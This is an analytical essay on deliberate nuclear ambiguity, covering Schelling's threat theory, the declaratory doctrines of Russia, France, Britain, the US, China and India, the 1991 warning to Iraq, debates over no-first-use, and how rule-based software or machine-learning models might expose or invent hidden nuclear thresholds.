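Suppose two navies confront each other, and each day carries a 1 per cent chance of a clash that grows into nuclear war. The total risk is about 5 per cent after five days and nearly 10 per cent after ten. If one government will accept a total risk of 5 per cent and the other 10 per cent, the first has to back down around the fifth day. Both countries are in real danger during the confrontation, even if neither government decides to start a war.

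Schelling's contest differs from a bluff because the danger is real from the first day, and it falls on the person making the threat too. A bluffer intends to do nothing, so he loses only his reputation if the enemy ignores the threat. A vague declaratory policy differs from both, because a president may know exactly where his threshold is and not publish it. The enemy is then uncertain, but nothing has been left to chance.

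The war in Ukraine has involved vague threats and real risks. According to *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023), Putin manipulated uncertainty to deter NATO from supporting Ukraine, while Biden tried to reduce it and to keep US and Russian forces from fighting each other. The results fit more than one theory because fear of escalation probably delayed some Western weapons, but Western governments later sent many of them anyway.

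Schelling thought the uncertain element had to come from "somewhere outside of the threatener's control". Pauly and McDermott, political scientists at Brown University, disagree in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023). Unless someone has built an automatic retaliation system, an accident does not start a nuclear war until a leader decides how to respond. If leaders are fully rational, they will always stop short of destroying themselves, so it is hard to see why the risk should frighten anyone. Pauly and McDermott's answer is that leaders are not fully rational, and that their opponents know this. They describe three sources of risk:

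- Accidents, such as a collision when a pilot flies too close to an enemy aircraft. Leaders still choose their response, but may respond badly.
- Failures of self-control, when a leader panics, wants revenge or misreads what the enemy is doing.
- Loss of control over others, such as an officer with pre-delegated authority. The enemy's leader, who can also escalate, belongs here too.

They would replace Schelling's slippery slope with a series of ledges. A climber who falls lands on the next ledge, hurt and frightened, and has to decide whether to climb back or jump. The uncertainty comes from that decision. An enemy may fear what the leader will decide, even if the leader is sure of his own self-control.

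This explains something that Schelling left unclear, but the evidence for it is indirect. Pauly and McDermott illustrate their mechanisms with past crises and general psychological research, which cannot show how often a frightened leader would escalate rather than concede. An essay in *Policy Roundtable II-5* from RJISSF, an online forum for security scholars, points out that expecting to bear historical responsibility discourages careless decisions. It also argues that Schelling's idea survived after 1990 mainly out of habit.

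The Cuban Missile Crisis is inconclusive evidence for the theory. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles when the risk grew, as the theory predicts, but Kennedy had also secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

### What the official texts leave open

The main official texts are vague about different things:

| State | Threshold | Scale and timing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Five conditions, some very broad | Deliberately uncertain | President |
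| France | "Vital interests", undefined | One possible warning strike; no graduated nuclear war | President |
| Britain | "Extreme circumstances of self-defence" | Deliberately ambiguous | Prime minister |
| United States | "Extreme circumstances" | Open | President |
| China | Only after a nuclear attack | Open | Not fully disclosed |
| India | After a nuclear attack, and possibly a major chemical or biological one | "Massive" retaliation | Political leadership, through a Nuclear Command Authority |

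Russia's text is the most detailed about the threshold. Under the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), nuclear use becomes possible if Russia receives reliable data on a ballistic missile attack, or on a "massive launch" of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross its border. It also becomes possible if an enemy disables infrastructure that Russia's nuclear forces need to respond. The broadest condition is a conventional attack that creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty "and (or)" territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The 2020 version required a threat to "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. The 2024 text also lists as a principle "uncertainty for a potential adversary in terms of scale, time, and place".

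None of the conditions obliges Russia to act. Ukrainian troops held part of Russia's Kursk region when Putin approved the text. On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones struck long-range bombers at several Russian air bases, which a broad reading could treat as an attack on Russia's ability to respond. Putin did not use nuclear weapons in either case, and because the word "critical" is open to interpretation, he did not have to explain why. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, published by the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), interprets the revision as an attempt to intimidate NATO that did not make nuclear use in Ukraine more likely. Events so far fit that interpretation, but they would also fit a small increase in the risk.

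France says much less about when it would use nuclear weapons and rather more about the scale of their use. In a speech on 2 March 2026, published as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (2026), Macron said that France had deliberately never defined its vital interests precisely. "Nos lignes rouges ne sont pas lisibles," he said ("our red lines are not readable"). Those interests cover French territory, including overseas, but extend beyond the country's borders. He rejected a gradual nuclear exchange but kept the possibility of a single nuclear warning, which France would not repeat, to show an enemy that the conflict had changed in nature.

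Macron also ordered more warheads and said France would no longer publish the size of its arsenal, which Euronews (2026) puts at about 290 warheads. The secrecy makes France's capability more ambiguous as well. Britain similarly stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile in 2021.

Britain states its ambiguity most openly. The UK government's *UK Nuclear Deterrent National Endeavour* (2026) describes "deliberate ambiguity about precisely when, how, and at what scale" it would consider nuclear use. The government's *UK Nuclear Deterrence Policy Booklet* says the purpose is to "complicate the calculations of a potential aggressor". Britain limits this ambiguity with an assurance, quoted by NTI, not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Arms Control Association's *How Will the Labour Party Shape UK Nuclear Weapons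 Policy?* finds Britain's ambiguity incompatible with its promise of transparency about doctrine. The two do conflict if transparency means revealing when Britain would use the weapons, but Britain could explain how it judges an attack's legality without revealing that.

Both the 2018 and 2022 US nuclear posture reviews allow for nuclear first use in extreme circumstances, including after some non-nuclear attacks, according to the Arms Control Association. The 2022 review described the range of such attacks as narrow. Colby told the Senate in March 2026 that the declaratory policy from Trump's first term was "very good", Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. In August, Correll said that the policy had not changed, according to Breaking Defense (2026). It is unclear from these remarks whether the 2018 or the 2022 wording now applies, or whether officials see any difference. The officials also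 gave little indication whether the additional tactical weapons would be for starting a nuclear conflict or responding to one.

China has promised since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", but there are doubts about what would count as first use. Chinese writers have debated whether a conventional attack on China's nuclear missiles should trigger a nuclear response. China has also built missile silos and warning satellites that could let it launch before an attack lands. Such a launch would be compatible with the pledge if the warning were true, but a false alarm could lead China to use nuclear weapons first while its leaders believed they were keeping their promise.

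India's 2003 statement of its no-first-use pledge leaves open the option of a nuclear response to a major chemical or biological attack. In August 2019, Defence Minister Rajnath Singh said that India had strictly followed the pledge, but that what happened in future would depend on the circumstances.

Foreign governments also have a historical reason to doubt such pledges. The Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, yet documents found in East Germany after the Cold War showed that the Warsaw Pact had planned to use them early in Europe. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993.

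### The 1991 warning to Iraq

People often cite the Gulf War as a success for deliberate ambiguity. On 9 January 1991 Secretary of State James Baker met Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva and tried to give him a letter from President George H. W. Bush to Saddam Hussein. Bush warned that "you and your country will pay a terrible price" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oil fields or supported terrorism. Aziz read the letter but refused to take it.

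Bush had privately decided not to use nuclear weapons. Baker wrote in his memoirs that he purposely left the impression that a chemical or biological attack could bring nuclear retaliation. In Schelling's terms, this was a bluff, since Bush had not left the decision to chance.

Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons against the coalition. Aziz told the UN weapons inspector Rolf Ekéus in 1995 that Iraqi leaders had understood the warning as a nuclear threat. But Aziz had a reason to say so, because giving way to nuclear weapons is less embarrassing than giving way to conventional bombing. Baker had also warned him that a chemical attack would make removing the Iraqi government an American aim. Iraq might have held back because of that warning, because coalition troops had protective equipment, or because air attacks had disrupted its forces.

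The same letter failed to protect the oil fields, where Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. Saddam may have thought that nobody would use nuclear weapons over burning oil, or the letter may have had little effect on either decision. At most, the case suggests that a vague nuclear threat might work when the forbidden act is serious enough to make retaliation believable.

In *The Commitment Trap* (2000), Scott Sagan argues that ambiguous nuclear threats can be dangerous even if they sometimes work. If an enemy carries out the act the threat was meant to deter, the president may feel obliged to use nuclear weapons to protect his reputation, although he would not have done so without the threat. Vague wording does not remove this pressure if everyone understood what he meant.

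Suppose that without a threat there is a 10 per cent chance of a chemical attack, and a 5 per cent chance that the president would respond to one with nuclear weapons. The overall chance of nuclear use is then 0.5 per cent. If a vague threat halves the chance of an attack but raises the chance of a nuclear response to 20 per cent, the overall chance doubles to 1 per cent. The threat would have to prevent more than three-quarters of attacks to make nuclear use less likely. A president might still accept the higher risk in order to halve the chance of a chemical attack.

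Nobody knows the real numbers. Iraq never used chemical weapons, so the 1991 case did not properly test the trap, though Bush faced little pressure to respond to the oil fires with nuclear weapons. In *The "Commitment Trap" Revisited* (2023), a survey experiment with Americans, Michal Smetana and two colleagues found no sign that the public punished a leader for failing to follow through on a vague nuclear threat. This is evidence against one cause of the trap, but a president might still worry about what foreign leaders would think, which the survey did not measure.

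### No first use and the allies' objection

Supporters of a no-first-use pledge think ambiguity makes enemies assume the worst. Suppose the United States sends bombers to Asia during a crisis over Taiwan to reassure its allies. If Chinese leaders believe the United States might use nuclear weapons first, they have a reason to interpret the bombers as preparation for a nuclear attack and to put their own missiles on alert. A pledge could make it more believable that the bombers are there to reassure allies. Supporters also think a country with strong conventional forces gives up little by making the pledge, since it would hardly ever want to use nuclear weapons first.

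Governments that rely on American protection worry that an enemy might take an American pledge not to use nuclear weapons first to mean that it could attack them with conventional, chemical or biological weapons without risking a nuclear response. Britain and NATO refuse to make such a pledge for this reason, according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK keeps nuclear weapons first use ambiguity*. Some allies might also respond to an American pledge by building their own nuclear weapons. The 2022 US posture review considered a no-first-use policy and concluded that the level of risk would be unacceptable.

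Both arguments assume that the enemy would believe the pledge. If Chinese leaders dismissed it as propaganda, as many American officials dismiss China's, it would neither calm them nor encourage them to attack Taiwan. The worst case would be if only the allies believed it, because they would feel less protected while the enemy stayed just as afraid. Changes to the forces, such as putting less emphasis on destroying enemy missiles before launch, might therefore reduce misreading more than a pledge would.

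In his speech, Macron offered European partners joint exercises and temporary deployments of French nuclear forces, but not a guarantee in the strict sense. He argued that a rigid guarantee would lower the nuclear threshold and make France's enemies less uncertain. The claim about the threshold makes sense if the guarantee required France to use nuclear weapons earlier than it otherwise would. But the ambiguity that makes an attacker unsure whether France would defend Poland may make Poland unsure too.

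### Controlled ambiguity

A government can limit the risks of ambiguity by choosing what to leave open. Under controlled ambiguity, it leaves open the exact threshold, timing and scale of use, but states plainly who may order nuclear use, that a person must authorise it, and how other governments can reach someone to explain an accident.

Some of this exists already. The British, French, Russian and American governments all name the person who decides, and all four have made some promise of human control. Russia's 2024 text allows the president to tell other governments that Russia is ready to use nuclear weapons or has decided to, but this provision does not cover accidents. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union requires each side to inform the other immediately of an accident that could lead to a nuclear explosion.

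A communication channel between nuclear states has to work when it is needed. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, damaging property but killing nobody. The two militaries had a hotline, but India did not publicly acknowledge the accident until two days later. During a crisis, Pakistani commanders might not have waited that long for an explanation.

Controlled ambiguity gives up some of the leverage that Schelling described, because events have fewer ways to slip out of control if only the president can order use and he can quickly explain an accident. On Pauly and McDermott's account, much of the leverage would remain, because an enemy would still not know how the president would react to fear or humiliation. This makes controlled ambiguity easier to defend, but it also means that stating who decides does not remove the danger of a leader who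 decides badly.

### What software could do to an unstated line

A fixed-rule program cannot use a word like "massive" without a definition. If Russia wanted software to alert its president to a massive launch of drones, someone would have to choose a number, such as 200 crossing the border within an hour. The public doctrine would stay vague, but the software would contain an exact threshold, and a spy who read it could report that 199 drones would not trigger the alert. The alert may determine what the president hears about, though it is not a decision to launch.

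Rule-based programs need explicit conditions to work. An enemy might find the threshold for nuclear use in such a program, but this danger is conjecture because no public evidence shows that any government has written its declaratory policy into one. The risk would be greatest with automated retaliation, where the coded threshold could determine whether missiles are launched.

As the number of drones rises, a machine learning model's assessment will at some point change from a raid to a major attack. Nobody chose that threshold, and the government using the model may not know where it is. The resulting ambiguity is not deliberate, and the president cannot explain it to an ally or an enemy.

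Testers could look for the line by trying different inputs. If only one number mattered and the model always answered consistently, ten tests would be enough to find the line among 1,024 possible positions. Real situations involve many facts at once, so the search would be far harder, but software can run many thousands of tests. An enemy with a stolen copy of the model could run the same tests.

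Touchent's game is experimental evidence that some language models have hidden lines of this kind, and that changing the language can move them. It is not known whether software in a real command system would behave similarly.

An enemy's AI model might also infer a threshold that nobody has set. Suppose analysts ask it how far they can push France before France would consider a nuclear warning. The model has Macron's speeches, news reports and the history of past crises, but none of them contains the answer, because French presidents have deliberately kept it out. The model may give a confident answer anyway. It would also learn from a one-sided record, since no provocation of a nuclear-armed state has so far led to nuclear retaliation. Even if 30 similar provocations had passed without a nuclear response, the chance of a nuclear response to the next one could be as high as 9.5 per cent,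 at the 95 per cent confidence level.

Human analysts also make such inferences. The French think tank IFRI noticed that Macron's speech omitted the usual phrase about inflicting "unacceptable damages" on an enemy, and treated this as a significant change in doctrine. Yet the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Time for Strategic Clarity*, which discusses the same speech, still uses "unacceptable damage" to explain the size of the arsenal. IFRI also found that the French text says deployments to allied countries depend on circumstances, implying a crisis, while the English version says only that they are temporary, so a model that read only the English could miss the condition.

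Software might make such errors more often than people do, and leaders might trust the errors more when they come from software, but both claims are conjecture. Researchers could test the first by writing documents about an imaginary country that has deliberately never stated its nuclear threshold, then asking several models and a group of human analysts where the threshold is. The correct answer would be that the documents do not show it, and the researchers could count how often each group named a threshold anyway.
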